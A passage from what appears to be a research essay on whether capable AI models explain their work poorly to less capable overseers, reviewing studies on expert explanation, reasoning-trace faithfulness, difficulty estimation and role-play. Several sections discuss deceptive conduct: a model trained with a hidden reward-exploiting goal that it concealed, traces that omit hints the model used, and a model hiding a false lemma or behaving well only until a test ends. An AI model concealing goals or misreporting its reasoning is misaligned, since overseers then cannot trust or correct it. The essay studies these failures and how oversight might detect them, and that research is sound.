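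The advantage of a typical cardiologist over a typical medical student is probably smaller than in this experiment, because the researchers deliberately used the two most coherent texts by cardiologists and the two least coherent by medical students. The experiment therefore tests coherence at least as much as expertise. However, Lachner and Nückles cite similar results from Boekhout and colleagues, who had novices study worked examples by experts and by intermediates. The experts' examples again led to better transfer but made no difference to factual knowledge.

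In his lecture *Erklären als Kernkompetenz von Lehrenden* ("Explaining as a core skill of teachers"), Nückles (2018) reports that receiving an expert's explanation had a standardized effect of 0.34 on transfer. The effect fell to 0.18 and was no longer statistically significant when the analysis controlled for cohesion, meaning how well the sentences and ideas connect. Cohesion therefore accounts for about half of the advantage.

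When the analysis took account of abstractness instead, the effect rose to 0.54. This could be because abstractness hindered readers somewhat but the experts' other strengths more than made up for it, though Lachner and Nückles found no clear effect of abstractness on transfer. Either way, a text can leave out much and still teach well if it shows how the remaining ideas depend on one another.

### Mathematicians and mathematics teachers

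The cardiologists knew more than the medical students about everything relevant. A more demanding test compares people who know more about a subject with people who know more about teaching it. Nückles describes a 2016 study in which he and Lachner asked mathematics professors and experienced schoolteachers to explain how to find the maximum or minimum of a quantity. The professors gave more reasons for the steps, and the teachers gave more instructions for carrying them out. Students who read the professors' explanations were better able to apply the method.

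Greater subject knowledge predicted explanations with more reasons, but Nückles also considers the possibility that school mathematics encourages teachers to treat the subject as a toolbox. In a follow-up experiment, 54 experienced teachers read a comic, imagined teaching either a mathematics club or a course for the final school examination, and then wrote an explanation. Those who imagined the club included more reasons and fewer instructions. The imagined situation changed what the teachers thought the explanation was for, but it did not change their knowledge. Some of the professors' advantage may therefore have come from their habits.

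Evidence from ordinary classrooms is less clear. Researchers there usually separate content knowledge, or knowledge of the subject, from pedagogical content knowledge, or knowledge of how students learn the subject and where they go wrong. Baumert, Kunter and colleagues (2010), in *Teachers' mathematical knowledge, cognitive activation in the classroom, and student progress*, examined how important both are for teaching in secondary schools. Reviewing earlier work, Blömeke, Jentsch and colleagues (2022), in *Opening up the black box*, describe the effects of teachers' knowledge on achievement as inconsistent or at best weak. If a strong version of premise 1 were true, we would expect greater subject knowledge to do clear harm. But a year of lessons involves much besides explanation, including keeping order and choosing exercises, so a weak overall effect could hide a larger one on explanations.

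### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the researchers measured. In the wiring study, novices taught by beginners did better on the task they had practiced, while those taught by experts did better on a new one. The medical studies found no difference in factual knowledge but a clear difference in transfer. Someone who only needed to get one circuit working would have done better to ask a beginner, but might then have had more trouble with a different circuit.

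The answer also depends on whom experts are compared with. A beginner who has just learned to wire a circuit still remembers the steps and can describe them in concrete terms. A fifth-year medical student knows a great deal of detail but has no settled way of organizing it. We can learn little about one group from results with the other, and people at some intermediate stage may have forgotten what was hard without yet seeing how everything fits together. No one seems to have tested the whole range, from beginner to specialist, on a single subject.

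Some tasks are also harder to put into words than others. Surgery and darts depend on movements that practice makes automatic. A cardiologist explaining why an infected heart valve can lead to a stroke, by contrast, is reporting a chain of causes that she learned in words and has probably explained many times. Automatization should impair such explanations less, although experts may still leave out reasoning that they perform quickly.

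Most of the learners in these studies could do little about a bad explanation. Levari's players and Lachner and Nückles's students read a fixed text, and the junior doctors in the colonoscopy study were only observing. Sullivan and colleagues say that learners are often reluctant to ask for further instruction. In live conversation, the explainer may see that a learner is confused. But none of these studies compared how well experts and less knowledgeable people fix a bad explanation once a learner asks a question, so it is unclear which group conversation would help more.

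Nückles, Wittwer and Renkl (2005) had computer experts answer laypeople's questions in writing. Some experts saw an accurate assessment of what the layperson knew, some saw a random one, and some saw none. Laypeople learned more and asked fewer follow-up questions when the expert had seen an accurate assessment. Misjudging a reader can therefore harm an explanation, as premise 1 requires. But the experts could avoid this harm without knowing less about computers. The experiment also didn't include advisers who knew less, and they might have benefited from the information just as much.

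All of these studies concern teaching, whereas oversight depends mainly on checking. Cohesion might also help with checking, because readers can check a claim more easily when they can see what it depends on. But cohesion might also make a wrong explanation more convincing.

The evidence therefore supports only a weaker form of Premise 1. Experts often misjudge what novices find difficult and leave out steps they perform without thinking. They may explain a task worse than a beginner would when the learner has to do that same task right away. When the learner needs to understand why something works or apply it to a new problem, the experiments mostly favor the person who knows more.

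## Five reasons a capable system might explain badly

AI models may share the human tendency to misjudge a less informed reader (premise 2), but different faults can produce the same bad explanation. Suppose a model writes a correct proof that depends on a lemma, an intermediate result with its own proof, but leaves the lemma out. The overseer reaches a line that begins "it follows that" and cannot see why.

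Current AI tools come close to this case. Tao (2026) finds in *Mathematics in the age of AI* that they write with almost flawless grammar but often dwell on trivial points and rush through the most novel parts of an argument.

The model may have misjudged its reader, which is the curse of knowledge. The other four reasons are different problems. The model may be unable to report how it found the proof, or its training may have rewarded correct answers but not clarity. It may be trying to mislead the overseer. Or there may be no explanation short enough for this overseer to follow.

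### How each cause works

A model that misjudges its reader may leave out a lemma because it overestimates how likely she is to supply it herself. A related error appears in role-play. Zhang (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, found that open-weight models let characters use remarks they could not have heard, although most of the models could correctly state what the character perceived. The error stopped when the models received only what the character observed. That fix is not available to a model explaining an answer, because it has to know the answer to explain it.

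A model may also lack access to the process that produced its answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One internal path estimates the rough size of the sum while another works out the last digit. When asked how it got 95, the model describes the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's explanations but had to learn to calculate without any such guide. Its explanation misreports how it did the calculation, though a reader can still use it to check the sum.

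Training can lead a model to explain badly even if it judges its reader well and can describe its work. Developers typically reward reasoning models for correct final answers. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reasoning Theater* that staying relevant and avoiding falsehoods usually help a model earn that reward, while brevity and clarity do not. In one of their examples, DeepSeek-R1 answered a multiple-choice question about the term "New World Order." Its internal activity indicated more than 90% confidence in one option from the start, but a reader could not have known this from its text, in which it said it needed to recall the term and then went through all four options three times.

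A model that aims to mislead leaves things out on purpose. Anthropic trained a version of Claude to pursue a hidden goal of exploiting the biases of the models that scored its outputs. The model was reluctant to reveal the goal when asked, but researchers found signs of it in the model's internal activity. A model with a correct proof has little to hide, unless, for example, it copied the lemma from a file it had no permission to open. The greater danger is that the model omits a lemma because it is false, since the overseer would see the same gap as if the lemma were true.

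Finally, the subject itself may be hard to explain. The lemma's proof might run to hundreds of pages or use concepts that take a year to learn, so the reader wouldn't be able to follow it even if the explainer were honest and understood her perfectly. *Truth Without Comprehension* (2025) anticipates AI proofs too large for anyone to verify in a lifetime. At 20 pages a day, the estimated 60,000-page version of the Riemann proof would take more than eight years to read.

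These causes predict different trends, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

| Cause | Expected pattern as ability grows | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| The model misjudges the reader | Its estimates move further from what the reader can do, unless it also gets better at judging readers | Information about the reader, or feedback from one |
| It cannot report its own process | On tasks of fixed difficulty, less of the real work appears in the text | Inspecting internal activity; training the model's reports to match its behavior |
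| Training rewarded only correct answers | No fixed trend, because it depends on what developers reward | Rewarding explanations that a weaker reader can use |
| It aims to mislead | Gaps get harder to notice and fall where they affect the verdict | An opposing model, unpredictable checks, monitoring of internal activity |
| No short enough explanation exists | Explanations fail more often as models take on harder problems, whoever writes them | Formal certificates, splitting up the claim, or teaching the reader |

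*The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) quotes Levent Doğan, who asks why AI should become extremely good at proving theorems yet remain unable to explain them. If AI explains badly because nobody rewarded clarity, there is no reason why it should remain unable to. *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (2026), about AI-guided proofs in one branch of analysis, reports that the gains from newer models are perhaps most obvious in the clarity and organization of the writing. But if AI explains badly because no short explanation exists, progress makes the problem worse, because better models will prove theorems that are harder to explain.

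Rewarding clarity could also make a misleading model more persuasive. Tao thinks it could harm honest writing too, because human authors leave signs of what they found difficult, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually carefully written lemma. If every step of a proof looks equally easy, readers lose these signs of where to slow down.

### Does stated reasoning match what produced the answer?

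Most of the evidence on whether models can report their own process comes from reasoning traces. Anthropic distinguishes a trace's legibility from its faithfulness. In a common test of faithfulness, researchers add a hint to a question, such as a remark that an expert favors answer B. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies in which models frequently adopted the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

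An incomplete trace may still affect the model's answer. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) tested this with traces that had led small models to correct answers. They planted an error in one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. With Gemma-2-9B, the error led to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time on school mathematics problems, 22.3% on general-knowledge questions and 40.9% on harder reasoning tasks. Because the planted errors were of different kinds, they also compared numerical errors alone, which led to wrong answers about 16 times as often in hard arithmetic as in the school problems. The written steps seem to matter more when the model needs them to solve the problem.

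However, a model that ignores a planted error may have noticed it. Jia and Mu used another model to try to separate errors that were silently bypassed from those that were openly corrected. Among continuations that did not follow the error, the share sorted as silent bypass ranged from 4% to 89%, depending on the wording of the sorting instructions. In *Decorative Chain-of-Thought*, Saffarini used a stricter definition, which also required that the model could repeat the corrupted reasoning on demand. By that definition, the written reasoning did not drive the answer in about a fifth of trials on eleven leading models.

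Boppana and colleagues instead trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to predict its final answer from part of the trace, and had another model predict the answer from the text alone. On questions that mostly require recall, the probes could identify DeepSeek-R1's answer long before the other model could identify it from the text. On graduate-level science questions, the text and the probes became informative at about the same rate. The answer also showed up earlier in larger models than in smaller ones on the same recall questions. We would expect this if capable models do more of the work before they write anything. But overseers mostly need help with problems that are hard for the model too, and on those the trace was more informative.

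Even when the trace matters, a reader may not be able to tell which parts matter. Du and colleagues restarted a model many times from each point in its reasoning to measure how each step changed its chance of reaching the same final answer. In one geometry problem, two sentences that both began by raising a possible mistake looked equally important. One left the chance unchanged, but the other identified a sign error and raised it from about 52% to 94%. Models asked to pick out the important steps scored better than a simple baseline but well below the best achievable score.

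The strongest evidence that models can report something about themselves comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They reasoned that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. For example, a model judges whether a patient has heart disease and explains why. Other models then predict its judgment of a patient who differs in one or two details, with and without the explanation. The score is

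(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the explanation raised accuracy from 70% to 79%, the score would be 0.09/0.30, or 30%. Across 18 models, actual scores ranged from 11% to 37%. Explanations from other models that had given the same answer helped less, even when those models were stronger, so a model's own explanations seem to contain some information about it that other models' explanations lack.

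Between 5% and 15% of the explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. Faithfulness scores rose with size among the Qwen 3 models but showed no clear trend among proprietary ones, so these results show little sign of faithfulness collapsing as ability grows. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be consistent with themselves, proposes a similar test as a training target. Developers would change the factors that a model called decisive and reward it for behaving as its reasoning implied.

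Researchers disagree about whether such self-knowledge comes from monitoring internal states. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Lindsey reports that models can describe their internal states accurately, but not consistently. In one test, he injected a concept into Claude's internal activity and asked whether it noticed anything. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, object that the model may notice only that something is odd. When they used the prompt alone to push four open-weight models toward a concept, the models often reported an injection even though there had been none. They could not repeat the test on the models Lindsey used. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) gives evidence for a functional kind of self-monitoring, in which a model processes information about its internal state before deciding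 what to report. Still, noticing interference is much easier than reporting how one found a proof.

### Which human mechanisms carry over

A model never went through the stages a human beginner does, so it has no early struggles to forget. But it trained on text by and for beginners, including textbooks and questions from people who were stuck, and it has probably read far more about what confuses novices than a surgeon has. A model can have this information and still not use it, as Zhang's role-playing models show.

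Automatization, in which practice hides steps from the expert, has a closer counterpart in AI models. Du and colleagues found that the share of responses likely to be correct from the first step rose from 25% in the smallest model they compared to 39% in the largest. But interviewers could recover some of the steps that surgeons left out, whereas Claude never carried the 1 when it added 36 and 59. More questions would probably only improve its description of a method it did not use. On harder problems, a model may have an advantage over a human expert, because its trace can preserve intermediate steps that the expert would have to reconstruct from memory.

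*AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) finds that AI proofs tend to rebuild arguments from the foundations instead of citing established results, which may explain why they are so wordy. An expert with the curse of knowledge would do the reverse, so this finding is hard to reconcile with the curse being the main fault in AI proofs. A model could still explain the basics at length and misjudge how much explanation the most important step needs.

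Models have practical advantages too. Users can tell a model exactly who the reader is, and it can produce ten drafts in the time a teacher needs for one. It can also test a draft on a weaker model and rewrite the parts that model misunderstands. If writing an explanation biases a model the way speaking biased people in Keysar and Henly's experiment, a fresh copy might judge the draft better than the copy that wrote it.

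However, a weaker model is an imperfect substitute for a human overseer. If its training data included a lemma the overseer has never seen, it may accept a proof she cannot follow.

### Finding the cause of a missing lemma

An overseer should check that the lemma is really missing before looking for a cause. The proof may rely on a standard result that she doesn't know. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) distinguishes between arguments that assessors reconstructed and results they accepted from the literature, and requires checking any criticism against the manuscript.

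To test for the curse of knowledge, researchers can ask the model to estimate how likely the reader is to supply the lemma, then measure how often similar readers do. If the model estimates 80% and only 20% of readers succeed, it has misjudged them. If it estimates 20% but still leaves the lemma out, the curse does not explain the omission. One estimate could be wrong by chance, so researchers would need to test many proofs to see whether the model's estimates are consistently skewed toward its own ability.

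They can then give the model an accurate or a random profile of the reader, as Nückles, Wittwer and Renkl did with computer experts. If only the accurate profile leads the model to restore the lemma, the model probably lacked information about the reader. If a random profile works just as well, the model could already explain the step and only needed prompting, which suggests that training never rewarded clarity.

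The trace helps distinguish a model that cannot report its process from one that merely doesn't. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compares models' thinking with their answers to find this kind of mismatch. If the lemma appears in the trace but not in the finished proof, the model could have reported it. If it appears in neither, researchers can ask the model for it, then plant a false version in the reasoning and see whether the rest of the proof changes. If nothing changes, the model may have reconstructed the lemma after the fact. An overseer who only wants to check the theorem can still use the lemma if it is true and fills the gap.

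Intent to mislead is the hardest cause to test, because researchers have to vary what the model stands to gain. They could collect proofs with true and false lemmas and reward the model for acceptance in only some cases. A misleading writer should omit false lemmas more often when acceptance is rewarded, while a careless one should omit lemmas at about the same rate either way. Researchers could also present the proof as someone else's work and ask the model for its weakest step. If the model immediately identifies the false lemma, it can recognize the problem, which makes an innocent mistake less likely. But a model that recognizes the test might behave well until it is over.

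Researchers can test whether a short explanation exists by asking other models and human experts to explain the lemma to the same reader within the same number of pages. One success would show that it does, though repeated failures wouldn't rule it out. Formal proofs, at least, can often be compressed further. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) found that AI-written proofs achieve 31% of the available logical compression, compared with 73% for proofs in mathlib, a large library of human mathematics. Among proofs that call no automated tools, the figures were 55% and 86%. The length of an AI proof is therefore poor evidence that no shorter one exists, although a more compressed proof may not be easier to read.

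## Do language models misjudge what a less capable reader knows?

To explain something to a weaker reader, a model has to work out what the reader doesn't know and write accordingly. Researchers have tested these two abilities separately, mostly with exam questions and role-play. They have also tested whether models can imitate a weaker person, which an explainer may not need to do. Models tend to overestimate students, as human experts do, but only some of their errors look like a curse of knowledge, and several of the most capable models avoid the problem on at least one test. None of the experiments scored an explanation, so they don't show whether misjudging readers makes explanations worse.

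### Predicting which questions students find hard

Testing organizations record how many students answer each exam question correctly, so researchers can check a model's estimate of difficulty against real results. Li and colleagues did this with 21 models, using 667 questions from the United States medical licensing exam, 793 from Cambridge English reading tests, and about 2,700 from the reading and math parts of the SAT, a college admission test. The models saw each question with its correct answer and rated how hard students would find it.

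The researchers scored the ratings with Spearman's rank correlation. A model scores 1 if its ratings put the questions in the same order as the students' results, and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The average across all models and exams was 0.28. GPT-4.1 did best, with an average of 0.44, while the newer and more capable GPT-5 scored 0.34.

Li and colleagues conclude that high performance often makes it harder to estimate difficulty, but their figures look more like a plateau than a decline. The five models that answered the fewest questions correctly had an average rank correlation of 0.12, and the five that answered the most averaged 0.38. The weakest model, Llama 2 7B, scored 0.04. GPT-5 ranked first of the 21 models on the medical questions but third from last on math.

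Small differences between models probably mean little. In *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs* (2026), which uses Brazil's national secondary school exam, Gemini 2.5 Flash's rank correlation ranged from 0.14 to 0.41 depending on the prompt.

A low rank correlation is also poor evidence of a curse of knowledge. Suppose a model can answer every question and has the bias at the ω of 0.6 used in the earlier illustration. It would predict success rates of 80% and 68% for questions whose true rates are 50% and 20%. Both predictions are far too high, but they are in the right order. The same is true for any other pair of questions, so the model's rank correlation would be 1. A model that puts questions in the wrong order has some other problem, such as not knowing what confuses students.

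The curse should instead show up in how hard models rate the questions overall. Li and colleagues found that advanced models' ratings bunched together toward the easy end of the scale. Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?*, found the same thing in newer models, using what appear to be the same SAT reading questions. They asked models to label 217 questions as easy, medium or hard. GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 ordered the questions only slightly worse than GPT-4.1, with rank correlations of 0.46, 0.48 and 0.40 compared with 0.50. But GPT-5 labeled none of the questions hard, and GPT-5.4 labeled five hard and 180 easy, although 65 were actually hard. GPT-4.1, on a setting that reduces randomness, correctly identified 28 of the 65.

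This is what a curse of knowledge would look like, because the order is preserved while the level shifts toward the model's own ability. It is also some of the best evidence that the problem grows as models improve, though it comes from one company's models and one exam. GPT-5's labels got worse with more reasoning. Its score on Wang and colleagues' measure of agreement, which is 1 for perfect labels and about 0 for chance, fell from 0.41 with minimal reasoning to about 0.2 with medium or high reasoning.

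GPT-5 may have judged by a different standard, since "hard" has no fixed meaning. When Wang and colleagues told it to respond as a weak student, it began to label questions "hard", and its agreement on a larger set of questions rose from 0.14 to 0.43. GPT-5 therefore had information about difficulty that it did not use by default. The same instruction made little difference for most other models. A much smaller model, ConvBERT, reached 0.63 after the researchers trained it on about a thousand questions with known difficulty, so the text of a question contains more information about its difficulty than the large models were using.

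Another of Li and colleagues' results fits the curse of knowledge less well. If a model based its ratings on its own ability, it would rate the questions it gets wrong as harder than the ones it gets right. When such questions were compared in pairs, models rated the one they got wrong as harder only 56% of the time on average, where chance would give 50%. GPT-5 had the highest figure, at 67%. The mathematics teachers in Hellmann and Nückles's study, by contrast, followed their own sense of difficulty closely. The models could see the correct answers while rating, which may have made every question look manageable. Still, most of them seem to have rated questions as if students generally do well, largely regardless of which questions the models themselves got wrong.

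The models' ratings resembled one another more than they resembled the students' results, so combining several models' ratings does not reliably cancel out the error. Averaging the best models' ratings raised the rank correlation from 0.56 to 0.66 on math, but on the medical questions adding more models immediately lowered it.

An explainer also needs to distinguish steps that only weaker readers find hard from steps that everyone finds hard, which need explaining to everyone. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels*, asked 42 models, including GPT-5.5, how sharply each of the Cambridge questions divides strong students from weak ones. Among questions written for the same level of student, the median rank correlation between the models' estimates and real results was 0.01, and the best of 168 combinations of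 model and prompt reached 0.17. Examples with known values taught the models what values were typical but did not help them rank questions within a level.

### Predicting a student's next step

Exam statistics describe a whole population, but an overseer is one person with particular gaps. *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (Borchers, Vie and Azevedo, 2026) is closer to the overseer's case because it used recordings of ten individual students thinking aloud as they solved chemistry problems. GPT-4.1 read a student's latest remark and estimated the probability that the student would get the next step right. Its estimates averaged 69%, but the students got about 36% of the 630 steps right.

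The average estimate rose to 83% when the model also saw the problem, the student's earlier entries and the tutoring software's feedback. If we assume the model could do every step itself, the two averages correspond to an ω of about 0.51 and 0.74, compared with roughly 0.46 for the trainee mathematics teachers.

Information about the reader is supposed to remedy the curse, so it is worrying that extra context made the estimates worse. However, much of that context described the problem, and seeing the whole problem may have made the next step look more obvious to the model. None of the context assessed what the student knew, which is the kind of information that helped the computer experts in Nückles, Wittwer and Renkl's experiment.

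The size of the error also depended heavily on the answer format. When GPT-4.1 had to answer yes or no instead of giving a probability, it predicted success on 42% of the steps with little context and 56% with more. On the same assumption as before, ω falls to about 0.09 and 0.31, respectively.

A comparison with a weaker model suggests that ordinary optimism explains part of the error. The curse of knowledge should affect a model less if it knows less chemistry, yet WizardLM-2 7B, a small open-weight model, gave average estimates of 82% and 91%, even higher than GPT-4.1's. Loewenstein and colleagues found similar optimism in people who did not know the solution to the puzzle used in their study.

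GPT-4.1 was also close to guessing about which steps would cause trouble. Its probabilities had a correlation of only 0.03 with the students' successes, or 0.10 with the extra context. For someone writing an explanation, this is arguably worse than optimism. A writer who knows she overestimates her readers can explain every step in more detail, but she can't tell which step most needs explaining if her estimates are almost unrelated to where readers fail.

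### Acting on what another person doesn't know

A model may judge a reader correctly and still write as if it hadn't. Psychologists call the ability to reason about what other people know, want or intend theory of mind. *SimpleToM* (2024) reports that leading models of the time could often identify what a character in a story knew but were much worse at using it to predict or judge the character's behavior. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) defines the gap as

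accuracy on questions about mental states − accuracy on questions that require applying them

A model that gets 90% of the mental-state questions right and 60% of the others has a gap of 30 points. A model that does equally badly on both kinds of question has a gap near zero, so a small gap doesn't necessarily mean the model does well.

The role-playing models that Zhang studied show a similar gap. In one scene, a character who doesn't know Spanish overhears two mechanics say in Spanish that there is a mirror in the warehouse, and a companion asks the character what they said. The model playing the character can read the Spanish, so it has to answer as if it couldn't.

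A character might mention the warehouse by chance, so Zhang paired each of the 480 scenes with one that differs only in the hidden fact. He took the share of replies that mentioned the scene's own object or place and subtracted the share that mentioned the other scene's. A model that guessed would mention both equally often and score about zero, while one that always repeated the hidden fact would score 100 percentage points.

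Across 11 open-weight models, the average score was 67 points for speech in a language the character didn't know and 72 points for speech the character couldn't hear. Most of the models understood the restriction. When Zhang asked them out of character whether the character could understand the speech, ten of the 11 answered correctly in at least 87% of scenes. Models leaked just as much in the scenes where they answered correctly. One character said people were talking about an envelope, complained of not understanding a word, and then mentioned a parking lot. The hidden facts also affected what characters did. In a test with four of the models, changing the hidden location raised the share of characters who searched the new location by 49 to 63 percentage points.

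Larger models generally leaked more within two families. In the Qwen3.5 family, the score for unknown languages rose from 14 points in the smallest model to 83 in one about ten times its size. In the Gemma 4 family, it rose from 13 to 70, then fell to 46 in the largest model. The smallest models may have leaked less partly because they understood the hidden speech less well.

The trend does not continue among the most capable models. Five of the six proprietary models Zhang tested rarely leaked. GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 never scored above 1 point in the main tests, Claude Opus 5.5 stayed at or below about 5, and Gemini 3.1 Pro at or below 9. Their characters still passed on about 99% of the speech they could hear and understand, so the low scores did not come from refusing to talk. The exception, Claude Sonnet 5.5, scored up to 36 points. More reasoning effort cut its score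 from 26 to 3 on one version of the test, but thinking rarely helped the open-weight models.

Two of the six models did much worse when Zhang changed the layout of the scene and other details of the prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 0 to 21 points, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 went from under 1 to 13. The other four stayed at or below 1. The results for these four are strong evidence against the claim that the failing cannot shrink as ability grows, at least for this kind of task. However, the open-weight and proprietary models differ in training as well as ability, so we can't tell which accounts for the results.

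Role-play may also exaggerate the failing. Fiction often translates foreign speech for the reader and describes what the characters failed to notice, so Zhang suggests that models are continuing stories the way stories are usually told. Models that wrote the line as the scene's author leaked nearly as much as models that played the character. Role-play also tests whether a model can withhold a hidden fact, not whether it can supply a missing step, so a model that never leaks could still leave out a lemma its reader needs.

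*Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind* (2026) reports how nine leading models that can process images did on a version of the director task, which psychologists developed for people. A director asks for one of several objects, but the object that seems to fit the request best is one that only the participant can see, so the participant should choose another. The models correctly identified what the director could see 71% of the time, but moved the right object only 12% of the time. In 78% of the trials, they moved the one the director couldn't see. In a human study that the paper cites, adults reached for the wrong object 24% of the time and young children 52%.

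The average success rate was 12%, but seven of the nine models failed all 12 trials and Gemini 3.0 Pro passed all 12. When the models were asked, just before the request, what the director could see, the average rose to 59%. GPT-5.5 went from no successes to ten out of 12, though GPT-5.4 still had none.

Zhang told models to list what the character could perceive and then answer from the list. This reduced leaks by 65% on average, but it worked only when the list was correct. Some models put the hidden facts in their lists and then used them. A model could similarly list what its reader knows before writing an explanation, but if it misjudges the reader, as models often did with the exam questions, the list will contain the same mistake.

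*Beyond Sally-Anne* (2026) finds many cases in which models playing a coordination game correctly tracked what both players knew but still failed to coordinate. When the models had no information about the other player, their most common error was to fall back on their own perspective. A model that explains a proof to an unknown overseer has similarly little information about its reader.

### Playing a weaker student

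An explainer doesn't have to imitate its reader, but a model that could imitate an overseer would let developers test explanations without taking up the overseer's time. This is difficult because developers train models to be capable and to correct themselves, while a realistic simulated student has to make mistakes and persist in them. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) calls this the competence paradox.

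Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska (2026), in *Too Smart for Its Own Good?*, studied simulated pupils that teachers use for practice. One of them, a third grader named Raphael, always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger, so he works out 325 − 74 as 351. In one conversation, a teacher asked how many of his 325 apples would be left if the teacher took 30. Raphael's method gives 315, but he answered 295, which is correct.

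The researchers classified 488 cases in which a simulated pupil departed from its assigned profile. In just over half of them, the pupil showed knowledge or used methods it should not have had. This share ranged from 37% in an addition lesson to 67% in Raphael's subtraction lesson. Pupils also sometimes noticed mistakes they were supposed to be unaware of. The researchers chose the 130 conversations from a larger set because they contained violations, so the study shows how simulated pupils depart from their profiles but not how often.

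Xu and colleagues then took moments when a pupil had been too competent in the subtraction lesson and a science lesson, and reran them with several models. GPT-5.3 failed on subtraction 62% of the time when it saw only the teacher's question. When it also saw the preceding conversation, it failed between 70% and 90% of the time. More capable models generally failed less often, which is the reverse of what premise 3 predicts. However, the researchers had picked moments at which GPT-5.3 had already failed, which put it at a disadvantage against the other models. More reasoning effort did not reliably help. In conversations, GPT-5.5 failed slightly more often with high reasoning effort than with none.

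A language model simulating a student can also abandon its mistakes too easily when a teacher corrects it. A child who adds the numerators and denominators of fractions separately should change her answer when a teacher addresses that mistake, but not when the teacher explains something irrelevant. In *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?*, Do, Sonkar and Sachan (2026) measured this as the rate at which a model switched to the right answer after relevant feedback, minus its average rate after two other kinds of feedback. In one arithmetic test, Llama 3.3 70B switched 91% of the time after relevant feedback, 89% after feedback about a different misconception, and 73% when the teacher said only that the answer was wrong. Its score was 0.91 − (0.89 + 0.73)/2, or 0.10.

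Do and colleagues gave the models the student's wrong answer but not the misconception behind it, which made the task harder than playing Raphael. A model that cannot infer the misconception has little basis for treating the two explanations differently. But fine-tuning on examples of students who changed their minds only for good reasons raised the score by up to 0.56.

Simply telling a model to be weak has much less effect. When Li and colleagues told GPT-5 to answer SAT math questions as a student with limited mastery, its accuracy fell only from 92.4% to 91.4%. *From Mastery Profile to Simulated Response* (2026) reports that models also tended to perform at their own level on 379 SAT algebra questions, whatever level of student they were playing.

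Yet simulated students can be informative as a group. In *Take Out Your Calculators* (Acquaye, Huang and colleagues, 2026), models answered 631 math questions from a national assessment while playing classes of students of varying skill. The share of simulated students who got each question right correlated with real results at up to 0.75 in fourth grade, 0.76 in eighth and 0.82 in twelfth. Asking models directly how many students would succeed worked poorly. A simulated class may be useful even if none of its students is realistic, because they only need to make more mistakes on the questions that real students find harder.

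Acquaye and colleagues report that models with weaker mathematical abilities predicted question difficulty better, which would fit a curse of knowledge. But their results suggest that a model's family matters more than its mathematical ability. Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3 8B solved similar shares of the questions (83% and 81%), but the correlations for their eighth-grade difficulty predictions were 0.72 and 0.44. Among three Gemma models of increasing ability, the correlations rose from 0.61 to 0.70 and 0.72.

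A model imitating a novice can also say too much. Borchers and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to continue students' thoughts as a novice would. After one student had said only "Two atoms," the model continued with a step-by-step solution to the whole problem. Its text was longer and more coherent than the students' own remarks, and extra context increased the difference. This is poor imitation, but it could be a good explanation, since a stuck student might benefit from seeing every step.

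Language models may imitate less capable people badly partly because of the training that turns them into assistants. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) compared how well models predicted what people say in conversations before and after this training. Before it, the models predicted human remarks about as well as their own output, but afterwards they predicted their own output very well and human remarks much less well. The models were fairly small, and the conversations were online discussions, chats with AI and task-oriented dialogues, so the result may not carry over to capable models playing students. If it does, the problem comes partly from training models to sound like assistants and need not get worse as models become more capable.

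## Does explanation quality rise with problem-solving ability?

Premise 3 is that the failing does not shrink as models become more capable. Difficulty ratings and role-play test this only indirectly, because nobody had to use what the models wrote to learn or check anything. In other experiments, researchers measured how well weaker models did after reading stronger models' reasoning or taking lessons from AI tutors. Models that were better at solving problems did not reliably give better or worse help. Their training and what researchers asked them to write seem to have mattered more.

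### Reading part of a stronger model's reasoning

Roytburg and colleagues measured transfer utility, their term for how useful a strong model's reasoning trace is to a weak model. They collected 84,396 traces from 12 open-weight reasoning models working on competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and logic puzzles from law school admission tests. They showed the beginning of a trace to a much smaller model, which had to continue the reasoning and give an answer. They repeated this, adding three sentences at a time, until the small model had the whole trace. They counted only traces that reached the correct answer.

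First-order transfer utility is the small model's average accuracy across all these portions. If μ(x) is its accuracy after reading the first x% of the traces, and X is the set of percentages tested (2, 4, 6 and so on up to 100), then

first-order transfer utility = (1/|X|) × Σ μ(x), summed over every x in X

Suppose a small model sees a quarter, a half, three-quarters and then all of each of model A's traces, and answers 20%, 30%, 40% and 90% of the questions correctly. Model A scores (20 + 30 + 40 + 90)/4 = 45%. With model B's traces, the small model gets 40%, 60%, 70% and 90%, so B scores 65%. B scores higher because its partial traces are more useful, even though the two models' complete traces are equally useful. A trace that skips steps a small model needs to continue would score poorly.

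A trace could also score well by stating the answer in its first sentence. To detect this, the researchers calculated second-order transfer utility, which is high when the small model's first correct answers are spread evenly through the traces and low when they bunch together. Models that scored higher on one measure tended to score lower on the other, with a correlation of −0.51.

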